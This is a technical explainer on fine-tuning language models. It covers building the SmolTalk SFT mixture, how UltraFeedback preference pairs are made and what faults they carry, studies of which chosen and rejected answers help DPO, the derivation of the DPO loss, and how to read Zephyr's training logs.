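No dataset scores best on every benchmark. Longer conversations clearly help on MT-Bench, where every test has two turns, and they raise Magpie-Pro's score by more than a point. OpenHermes is the best dataset for knowledge and nearly the best for math, yet its MT-Bench score is barely above the minimum of 1. *SmolLM2* doesn't explain this result. A model that does this well on the other tests can probably still answer questions, so a formatting problem seems more likely than bad data, and the MT-Bench score alone shouldn't rule the dataset out.

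An SFT dataset can improve a model's conversation while making it worse at things it could already do. In the same table, the base model scored 31.1 on grade-school math and 19.4 on MMLU-Pro before any fine-tuning, but only 14.6 and 12.2 after training on the single-turn Magpie-Pro data. Differences in test settings may account for some of this drop.

### What went into SmolTalk

SmolTalk's developers responded to these uneven results by combining datasets that each worked well for some tasks and generating new ones for the tasks those didn't cover.

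| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| General conversation and instructions | 533,000 |
| Summarizing and rewriting | 189,000 |
| Math | 162,000 |
| Calling software functions | 88,000 |
| Python code | 51,000 |
| Instructions with precise constraints | 36,000 |
| System messages (standing instructions from the developer) | 36,000 |
| Long documents | 4,000 |

Most of SmolTalk's general conversation comes from Magpie-Ultra, for which Llama 3.1 405B generated a million three-turn conversations. Smaller Llama models checked the quality and safety of the instructions, a reward model scored the conversations, and the team used another model to find and remove conversations that nearly repeated the meaning of others. SmolTalk includes 431,000 of the remaining conversations.

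The data with precise constraints went through much harsher filtering. Qwen2.5 72B wrote 550,000 instructions of the kind that IFEval uses, along with responses. Removing contradictory instructions and incorrect responses left 56,300 examples. The developers then deleted every example that shared a run of ten words with IFEval, which left 36,000. More than a third of the 56,300 examples had overlapped with the test, although Qwen had supposedly written them from scratch.

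These examples and the new summarizing and rewriting data raised the Magpie-Ultra model's IFEval score from 35.5 to 48.2. Much of that gain probably came from training on the type of question used in IFEval, since the MT-Bench score barely changed (5.22 to 5.28).

The math datasets also helped most on different benchmarks. When MetaMathQA made up a fifth of the mixture, the grade-school math score rose from 19.9 to 47.1. NuminaMath raised that score only to 25.3, but it helped more with competition problems and raised the MT-Bench score from 5.28 to 5.99. SmolTalk contains both datasets.

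### What mixtures gained after 2023

UltraChat has no tool calls, system messages or long reasoning. SmolTalk had added tool calls and system messages by early 2025. SmolTalk2, the mixture for SmolLM3, also contains reasoning traces, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. These traces account for 0.8 billion of the mixture's 1.8 billion tokens. SmolLM3 officially supports six languages, and the mixture includes multilingual data with and without reasoning traces.

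Few public datasets had reasoning traces for everyday conversation or for languages other than English, so Hugging Face took prompts from datasets that lacked these traces and had Qwen3-32B answer them in its reasoning mode.

When a data mixture includes reasoning traces, Hugging Face recommends balancing it by tokens rather than by examples, because the two shares can differ widely. In an early trial for SmolLM3, one set of 835 hard problems made up about 1% of the examples but 11% of the tokens. The trials also showed that reasoning data did little for the model's direct answers, and direct-answer data did little for its reasoning, so each mode needs its own examples of most skills.

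### How mistakes in the data show up

| Mistake | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Wrong chat template or end marker | The model prints turn markers or doesn't stop after its answer |
| Lost system messages | The model ignores the role it should play |
| Duplicated prompts | Loss on held-out data looks good, but answers to new prompts don't improve |
| Teacher phrases | Unrelated answers open with the same words |
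| Too narrow a mixture | The model answers small talk as if it were an exam question |
| Too many epochs | Loss on held-out data rises while training loss falls, or DPO makes the model worse |

Template errors often involve the token that ends a turn. A base model may use a general end-of-text token while its chat template ends each turn with a different one. Hugging Face advises developers to make the two match, because otherwise the model may not stop where it should. Printing one training example exactly as the student will receive it takes a minute and catches most template errors.

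Duplicates are harder to spot because they rarely match word for word. UltraChat is likely to contain them because ChatGPT wrote many of the questions as variations on earlier ones, and up to five dialogues discuss the same web passage. If a team holds out dialogues at random to monitor training, the student may have trained on another dialogue about the same passage. Holding out whole passages or topics gives a more accurate measurement.

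Benchmarks can miss serious faults. During work on SmolLM3, a bug deleted the system message from every training example. The scores looked fine, and Hugging Face's team noticed the bug only when they asked the model to talk like a pirate and it didn't. Fixing the bug didn't change the scores.

The SmolLM developers were similarly surprised by WebInstruct, a science-heavy dataset that had seemed excellent. A model trained on it responded to "How are you?" with equations. To correct this, they wrote about 2,400 examples of everyday conversation, which make up 0.2% of SmolTalk.

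## Building preference pairs with AI labels

DPO needs two answers to each prompt and a judgment of which is better. Zephyr's team took the answers and the judgments from UltraFeedback, and many later experiments on pairing answers start from the same dataset.

### What UltraFeedback contains

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from user conversations in ShareGPT, and 10,000 each came from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a language model had rewritten to make them harder. Most of the rest came from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks. The remainder were questions with false premises and questions from TruthfulQA, which is also one of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests.

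The 17 models that supplied the answers include several sizes from the same family, such as Llama 2 chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models in one family tend to write in a similar style, and if one family always won, a student could learn its style instead of what made its answers good. With several sizes included, the same style appears in both good and bad answers. The team also varied the models' behavior by adding a short principle, for instance about truthfulness, to the system message before each answer.

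GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers in two ways. It rated the four answers to each prompt side by side on four aspects. Separately, it read each answer alone, wrote a critique as a tutor might, and gave one overall score of up to 10.

The aspect ratings seem slightly more reliable than the overall scores. Cui and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in which UltraFeedback scores they used. Across four datasets, the model trained on aspect ratings matched human choices 71.0% of the time, and the one trained on overall scores 69.9%. Most of that gap came from a single dataset. The aspect ratings may be more reliable because GPT-4 can compare the answers when it gives them, and so applies a steadier standard.

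### From four scores to one pair

Four answers can form six pairs, and Zephyr's rule keeps only one. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why Einstein won the Nobel Prize. He received it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two correct sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
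| B: correct, but a full page long | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.50 |
| C: two sentences crediting relativity | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| D: a vague line about his genius | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |

A best-against-worst rule always pairs A with D. Zephyr's rule also chooses A, but it rejects B, C or D with equal probability. The average score gap is 1.5 points under Zephyr's rule and 2.5 under best-against-worst.

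The pair of A and D mostly teaches the student to answer the question, which it can usually do after SFT. Rejecting C teaches it to avoid a confident factual error, and rejecting B teaches it to respect a length limit. Tunstall and colleagues chose the rejected response at random to get this variety and difficulty.

They didn't publish a comparison of the two rules, but later work suggests that the choice matters little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues in which the two rules performed similarly on several tasks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes an even simpler method, which picks two answers at random and has a judge model decide which is better. Training on those pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.6 points, compared with 3.6 for UltraFeedback's rule. The difference is small, comes mostly from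 IFEval, and was measured on one base model.

Random rejection produces many close pairs like A and B. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than one point. The paper splits the pairs into three groups by score gap and runs DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with wider gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2. Close pairs were still useful for SFT, so the paper recommends DPO for most of the data and SFT on the chosen answer for the 7,387 pairs less than half a point apart.

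### The scoring fault that Argilla found

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they chose the answer with the highest mean score. Argilla, a data annotation company, examined the released pairs and reported that they follow the overall score from the critiques instead. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) also describes the pairs as based on the overall score, so Tunstall and colleagues' description seems to be wrong.

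The difference mattered because some of the overall scores were faulty. When Argilla's team sorted the chosen answers by score, they found some with a perfect 10 but a harsh critique, and they traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. Since GPT-4's critiques of these answers were negative, an error in recording the scores seems more likely than poor scoring by GPT-4. If answer D above had received such a 10, it would have become the chosen answer, and DPO would have trained the student to prefer it to a correct one.

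Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four aspect ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of them. It then trained Notus from Zephyr's SFT model with Zephyr's DPO recipe, so only the preference data differed.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (first version) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MMLU | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| Grade-school math | 12.74 | 15.16 |
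| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |

The differences between Zephyr and Notus on the two chat benchmarks are too small to mean much. Zephyr's AlpacaEval score alone has a standard error of about one point. Notus gained two points on MMLU and in math. Both models' TruthfulQA scores are unreliable because UltraFeedback contains that test's questions, which Argilla said it would remove from later releases.

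Replacing half of the chosen answers had surprisingly little effect. The 2,000 faulty examples are only about 3% of the prompts, so most of the replacements must have happened because the two scoring methods disagreed about which answer was best. Often both answers were probably good.

### How well GPT-4's labels match human judgment

Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another on only 55% to 58% of the pairs, so by this measure a GPT-4 label is about as close to one person's opinion as another person's label would be. The 85% agreement reported for MT-Bench is higher largely because it leaves out ties.

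However, similar averages can hide larger disagreements that partly cancel out. On 266 comparisons between Cui and colleagues' own chat model and its competitors, GPT-4 gave their model an average win rate of 67.3%, close to the human figure of 64.3%. But on the Evol-Instruct prompts, people preferred the model 68.1% of the time and GPT-4 only 57.1%, while on the UltraChat prompts, people preferred it 46.3% of the time and GPT-4 61.0%.

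GPT-4 was also less reliable on math, code and logic, where it gave fewer ties and more losses than people did. An expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the human ones. For such prompts, a program can often replace the judge. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the example of preferring a correct math solution to an incorrect one. Another method is to request a text with and without a constraint, such as using only lowercase letters, and prefer the version that obeys it.

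Some errors in AI labels are systematic. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can favor answers because of their position, length or style. Position can matter in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 read all four answers in one prompt. GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar, Starling's dataset, but ranking doesn't remove this problem. A preference for long answers is harder to notice because the student learns to write longer answers, and a benchmark judge with the same preference scores them higher.

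The labels also favor helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the original labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A model trained on safety data matched them on 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Many of these prompts probably raise no safety issue, so the safety model's scores on those mean little. But the result gives no reason to expect that training on these pairs will make a model safer, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related conversations.

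### Learning from two weak answers

A student model can learn from a preference pair by imitating the chosen answer or by learning how the two answers differ. Zephyr's results suggest that learning the difference works better. When Tunstall and colleagues trained their SFT model for another round of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19. When they instead trained the SFT model with one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback, its score rose to 7.00.

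Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by making the chosen answers weak. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model that people rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. This left only answers from models weaker than the two students, both finished Llama chat models.

| Student | Before | After SFT on chosen answers | After DPO on pairs |
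|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points, whereas DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised it slightly, by 0.6 points.

In a simpler experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced it to 1.1. The original pairs had taught the model to add headings, far beyond the number in any training answer. DPO could amplify a small but consistent bias in AI labels, such as a preference for length, in the same way.

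Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3. Its developers had GPT-4o score strong models' answers to about 271,000 prompts, and the labels cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but used no judge. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | Average score of the model behind the chosen answers | Student's average after DPO |
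|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's GPT-4o-labeled pairs | Several, mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models matched the expensive data on this average of 11 benchmarks. But Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the student overall and far better at competition math (63.1 against 31.2), so the student may have learned some math from the chosen answers themselves. The Llama pairs are better evidence that pairs from a weak model can help, because they raised the student's score on grade-school math from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3.2 3B scored only 75.7.

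The size rule sometimes marks the worse answer as chosen. Its labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs, but using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. DPO can apparently tolerate many wrong labels if the chosen answers are better on average. It wouldn't tolerate a bias that pushes most labels in the same direction.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Let θ\* be the correct parameter vector, and let θ_c and θ_r be those of the stronger and weaker teachers, all with length one. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction

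θ_c − θ_r

The stronger teacher is closer to θ\*, so this difference points partly toward θ\* even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors push the student in other directions, but with many parameters those directions rarely line up with the student's own errors. For example, a student with 80% accuracy can usually improve by learning from teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy. A language model is much more complicated, so the proof shows how the effect could arise but doesn't predict its size.

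The two answers still have to differ enough in quality. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of different sizes, and GPT-4o rated samples of their answers from 1 to 5. The student improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, after which wider gaps added little. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made the student worse. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Hugging Face avoided such close pairs for SmolLM3 by using a much smaller model for the rejected answers.

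### Which wrong answers help most

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that mistakes from smaller models work better as rejected answers than the student's own mistakes, even though the student's own are the ones it needs to stop making. The students were Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments varied only the source of the rejected answers. Every chosen answer was a correct one from a strong teacher, and every rejected answer failed an automatic check.

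On code, training on a smaller model's mistakes beat training on the student's own in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model. For the 14B student, using a 3B model's mistakes added 3.1 points on code and 1.9 on math. In another test with the same student, the researchers gradually replaced its mistakes with those of a 1B Llama model, and its code score rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. Generating answers with the smaller models took between 0.9% and about 50% of the computation needed with the student.

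One likely reason is that a good student's mistakes are often nearly correct. If the task is to return the largest number in a list `xs`, the answer `min(xs)` is clearly wrong. The answer `max(0, max(xs))` fails only when every number is negative, and making it less likely also discourages the correct part, `max(xs)`. To test this explanation, Cai and colleagues took several wrong answers to each prompt from the same 1.5B model and varied which ones they used as the rejected answers. Rejecting answers to which the student assigned low probability gave a score of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for high-probability ones.

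The wrong answers don't need to match the prompt. For most student models, gibberish worked little better than extra SFT on the chosen answers, but wrong programs taken from other prompts beat gibberish at every model size. Part of the benefit therefore comes from features common to weak code.

These experiments cover only code and math, where a program can confirm that an answer is wrong. In a chat dataset, the rejected answer is often acceptable but worse than the chosen one. Whether smaller models also provide better rejected answers for open-ended conversation remains to be tested.

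### How much the chosen answer matters

Pan and colleagues used the same Tülu 3 SFT model as Geng and colleagues but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gathered five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results corrected for answer length.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
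| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

The student started at 12.7 points. Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were held constant.

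They also derived the model that DPO would reach if training ran to its ideal end:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for answer y to prompt x. The terms π_w and π_l are the probabilities that y appears as a chosen or a rejected answer in the data, and β controls how far the student may move from the reference model. The preference data affect the student through the ratio of π_w to π_l. Rejected answers of different kinds can therefore give similar results if they differ only where chosen answers are rare. The ratio also explains how a student can learn from two weak answers, since a feature only has to be more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

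Most of the findings are compatible. Pan and colleagues show that better chosen answers help more than worse rejected ones, while Geng and colleagues show that the chosen answers don't have to be better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen answers came from a model well below the student's level. Pan's low-ranked answers probably include many from such models, since UltraFeedback's pool contains weak models from 2023. Cai's 3.1-point gain from better rejected answers is close to Pan's 2.9, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

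Geng's results suggest that the chosen answers do not set a ceiling on what the student can reach, at least for chat scores, contrary to Pan and colleagues' claim. Geng's student was trained on pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The student scored 36.1, about double that and about the same as Pan's best result, though it had many more prompts to learn from.

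A team building its own pairs should still use the best chosen answers it can afford, because they gave the largest gains in Pan's tests. Geng's results suggest that the team can save money on the labels instead if two models of clearly different ability can supply the answers.

### Fixed pairs or the student's own answers

A team can sample several answers to each prompt from the student, score them with a reward model and run DPO on a good and a bad one, instead of using fixed pairs like Zephyr's. This *on-policy* data contains answers the student actually gives, but it takes more work to build. Sampling five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt means generating about 320,000 answers, and a different student needs a new set.

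More samples also require a different pairing rule. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025) sampled up to 200 answers per prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. As the number of samples grew, pairing the best answer with the worst stopped improving results and sometimes made them worse. It worked better to reject an answer about two standard deviations below the student's average score for that prompt. For Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.9% to 19.6%. The worst of 200 answers may be so bad that it is too easy to tell from the best. This is less of a concern with UltraFeedback's four answers.

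Sampling only the rejected answers from the student can also make DPO little different from SFT. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that, when the chosen answers are fixed and β is small, this kind of DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers. In their experiment, it scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT. Cai and colleagues' results are also evidence against relying entirely on the student's mistakes, at least for code and math.

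A small share of on-policy data may be the best compromise. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10% into their fixed UltraFeedback pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. With weaker chosen answers, 10% added only about two points. Fixed pairs are the sensible choice for a first run because they need no sampling or reward model. If the results are promising, the team can sample answers to a tenth of its prompts and check whether the gain justifies the extra work.

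## Running DPO and reading its training logs

Once the preference pairs are ready, DPO trains on them with a single loss function. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective, and the derivation explains both the numbers in a DPO log and the method's main weakness.

### From reward to loss

RLHF trains a model π to earn a high reward r without drifting far from the reference model π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y that the model writes, it tries to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

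r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The second term penalizes drift. The log ratio, averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The model that does best at this has a known form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and the second has a reward 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the second answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the first and gets 88% of the probability. With β = 0.5, it gets only 60%, because a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

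Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula around and wrote the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Zephyr paper prints this equation without the first logarithm. This must be a slip, since the loss a few lines later includes the logarithm. If an answer becomes 148 times as likely and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.5 with the logarithm and 14.8 without it.

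The last step uses the same assumption as an ordinary reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the chosen answer y_w beats the rejected answer y_l is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π\* gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

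Each term inside the brackets is an answer's *implicit reward*, and the difference between the two is the *margin*. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert writes the calculation in four lines of code. He also advises computing the reference model's probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

### One pair, worked through

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 15.

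| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no change | no change | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises | +5 | −15 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −10 | −30 | −1.0 and −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

The margin also determines how strongly a pair affects the model's update, because the pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model orders the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

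In the last row of the table, the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times *less* likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower it even while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

### Why good answers can become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*: the loss falls steadily while the chosen answers lose probability.

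The chosen answer's probability can fall during DPO partly because the chosen and rejected answers often resemble each other. If both explain the photoelectric effect in similar words and the rejected one goes wrong only at the end, lowering its probability also lowers the probability of much of the chosen answer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) names UltraFeedback as a dataset where this is likely, because its answers come from different models responding to the same prompt. The paper also measured the fall in the chosen answer's probability on held-out test data.

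According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO update raises an answer's probability if the answer truly wins more often than the current model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. A consistently chosen answer should therefore become more probable. In the same analysis, the probability of an answer that never appears in the data doesn't change. But in a real network all answers share one set of parameters, so an update aimed at one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

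The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. For example, the chosen answer to a yes-or-no question might be "No" and the rejected one "Never". If both lose probability, some of it could move to "Yes". Razin and colleagues say the effect can be catastrophic even when the model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers.

They also point out that displacement isn't always a problem. A fall of 10 in log-probability, spread over a 200-token answer, makes each token only about 5% less likely on average. Any exact wording of a long answer is extremely improbable, and the model may have moved to a different wording that is just as good. In Zephyr's own run, the chosen answers lost probability while its chat scores rose.

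*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* notes that a common remedy is to add an SFT term for the chosen answer. This term adds more to the loss for the fall of 10 than for the rise of 5, so the two cases in the table no longer have the same loss.

### Zephyr's settings

Tunstall and colleagues trained for three epochs in batches of 32 pairs, with β = 0.1. The learning rate rose to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one fortieth of the SFT rate, over the first 10% of updates and then fell linearly. Because the batches were small, DPO took about 5,800 updates, compared with an estimated 280 for SFT.

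Hugging Face later varied these settings one at a time for SmolLM3, using a variant of DPO. Learning rates about ten times smaller than the SFT rate worked best, and higher ones damaged the model's extended reasoning. *The Smol Training Playbook* recommends trying rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the SFT rate. It cites Zephyr as an earlier example of a tenfold reduction, although Zephyr's published DPO rate is 40 times smaller than its SFT rate.

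The team tried β values from 0.01 to 0.99 and got the best results at 0.1. Lower values left the model worse than it was after SFT, probably because they let it drift too far from the reference. The playbook instead explains that a low β keeps the model close to the reference, but the formula above implies the opposite.

The amount of data mattered less than either setting. Scores were stable from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, apart from a drop in extended reasoning above 100,000. A team can therefore test its settings on a few thousand pairs before starting a full run.

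### What each stage added

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Compared with SFT alone, the full recipe gives a large increase only on MT-Bench, although Tunstall and colleagues wrote that it does so on both benchmarks. The AlpacaEval gain is 0.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered both scores, AlpacaEval by seven points, although they described it as having no impact.

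The model trained with DPO but without SFT scored only 4.76 on MT-Bench, partly because it printed empty turn markers after its answers. On a question about a runner who overtakes the person in second place, its answer, apart from the markers, was correct and matched the answer from the model trained with both SFT and DPO word for word. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing from the preferences.

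DPO alone doesn't teach the chat template, probably because chosen and rejected answers both end with the same marker. One half of the DPO loss gradient raises the marker's probability while the other half lowers it, whereas SFT raises it directly in every example.

A small amount of SFT may be enough. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different shares of Zephyr's 208,000 UltraChat dialogues before preference training (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, 2025). With 5% to 10% of the dialogues, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-set AlpacaEval 2 score.

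### Reading a log

Hugging Face published the log of its QLoRA version of Zephyr's DPO stage, which trained for one epoch. These are the final results on held-out pairs.

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.547 | Average DPO loss, which starts at 0.693 |
| Chosen reward | −0.861 | β times the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start |
| Rejected reward | −1.525 | The same for the rejected answer |
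| Margin | 0.664 | Chosen reward minus rejected reward |
| Accuracy | 0.742 | Share of pairs with a positive margin |
| Chosen log-probability | −336.2 | Sum over all tokens of the chosen answer |
| Rejected log-probability | −404.3 | Sum over all tokens of the rejected answer |
| Chosen and rejected logits | −0.147 and 0.071 | Average raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities |

An accuracy of 0.742 means that in 74% of pairs, the chosen answer gained more probability, or lost less, than the rejected one. It doesn't measure how often the model's own answers are correct, because the model doesn't write any during this test.

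If every pair had a margin of 0.664, the loss would be 0.415. The actual loss is higher because the margins vary, and a pair with a negative margin raises the loss more than a pair with a large positive margin lowers it. The logits are the least useful entry because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

Both rewards are negative, so both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely than under the reference model. The size of the drop depends on β, which the page doesn't list but which can be calculated from the log. Between the first and last measurements, the chosen reward fell by 0.906 while the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 90.6, so β must be 0.01. The chosen answers therefore lost about 86 in log-probability relative to the reference model, and the rejected ones lost about 153.

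Rewards from runs with different values of β aren't comparable, because the reward is the change in log-probability multiplied by β. The change in log-probability itself is a better measure of drift. In the full Zephyr run, the final chosen reward was −4.52, much lower than −0.86, but Zephyr used β = 0.1, so the log-probability of its chosen answers fell by only about 45.

The rest of the QLoRA log looks healthy. The held-out loss fell from 0.679 to 0.547 and leveled off, and the training loss stayed close to it. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.74, but both figures are rough. Every accuracy in the log is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests the software averaged it over only 256 pairs. That would give a standard error of almost three percentage points.

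Several patterns in a log deserve attention.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The very first loss isn't 0.693 | The trained model and the reference model differ at the start, perhaps because of a wrong checkpoint |
| Loss stays near 0.693 and the margin near 0 | The learning rate is too low, or the labels are close to random |
| Training accuracy rises but held-out accuracy falls below 0.5 | Chosen and rejected answers are swapped in one of the two sets |
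| Training accuracy nears 1 within a few hundred updates | Something superficial, such as length or formatting, separates the answers |
| Chosen log-probability keeps falling but the margin doesn't grow | The model is drifting without ordering the pairs any better |
| Training loss nears 0 while held-out loss rises | The model is memorizing the training pairs |

Some faults don't show up in the training log. If the chosen and rejected answers are swapped in both the training and evaluation sets, the log looks fine while the model learns to prefer the worse answers. The log also looks fine when the judge has a consistent bias, so a team still has to read what the model writes.

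### Overfitting that didn't lower chat scores

Zephyr's three-epoch log, which Hugging Face published with the model, shows clear memorization.

| Point in training | Training loss | Held-out loss | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the first epoch | 0.554 | 0.496 | −0.02 | −1.53 | 0.80 |
| End of first epoch | 0.497 | 0.529 | −0.53 | −1.96 | 0.83 |
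| Start of second epoch | 0.092 | 0.537 | −1.14 | −3.16 | 0.78 |
| End of second epoch | 0.135 | 0.602 | −1.87 | −4.24 | 0.83 |
| End of third epoch | 0.005 | 0.752 | −4.52 | −8.31 | 0.78 |

The training loss dropped from about 0.5 to 0.09 as soon as training began a second pass over the same pairs, and training accuracy rose close to 100%. On held-out pairs, the loss was lowest after only 400 updates and ended above 0.693, the loss of a model that has learned no preferences.

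A loss this high is possible with 78% accuracy because the loss also depends on confidence. If the correctly ordered pairs added nothing, the other 22% would need an average loss of about 3.4, or odds of roughly 30 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer. The model still ordered about as many pairs correctly as before, but it had become far too overconfident. The changes in accuracy from row to row mean little, since the figures are all multiples of 1/64 and so probably come from just 64 pairs.

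Tunstall and colleagues got their best chat model after three epochs, although held-out loss was lowest after a fifth of an epoch. MT-Bench rose from 7.00 after one epoch to 7.34 for the final model, and AlpacaEval rose from 86.1 to 90.6.

They found this surprising and did not explain it. One possible explanation is that held-out loss measures how confidently the model ranks answers written by other models, whereas a chat benchmark tests the model's own answers. The model could become overconfident in its rankings while its answers still move toward the style that GPT-4 prefers. Training may also have caused damage that the two benchmarks don't detect, such as lower accuracy on unusual questions or less variety in the answers.

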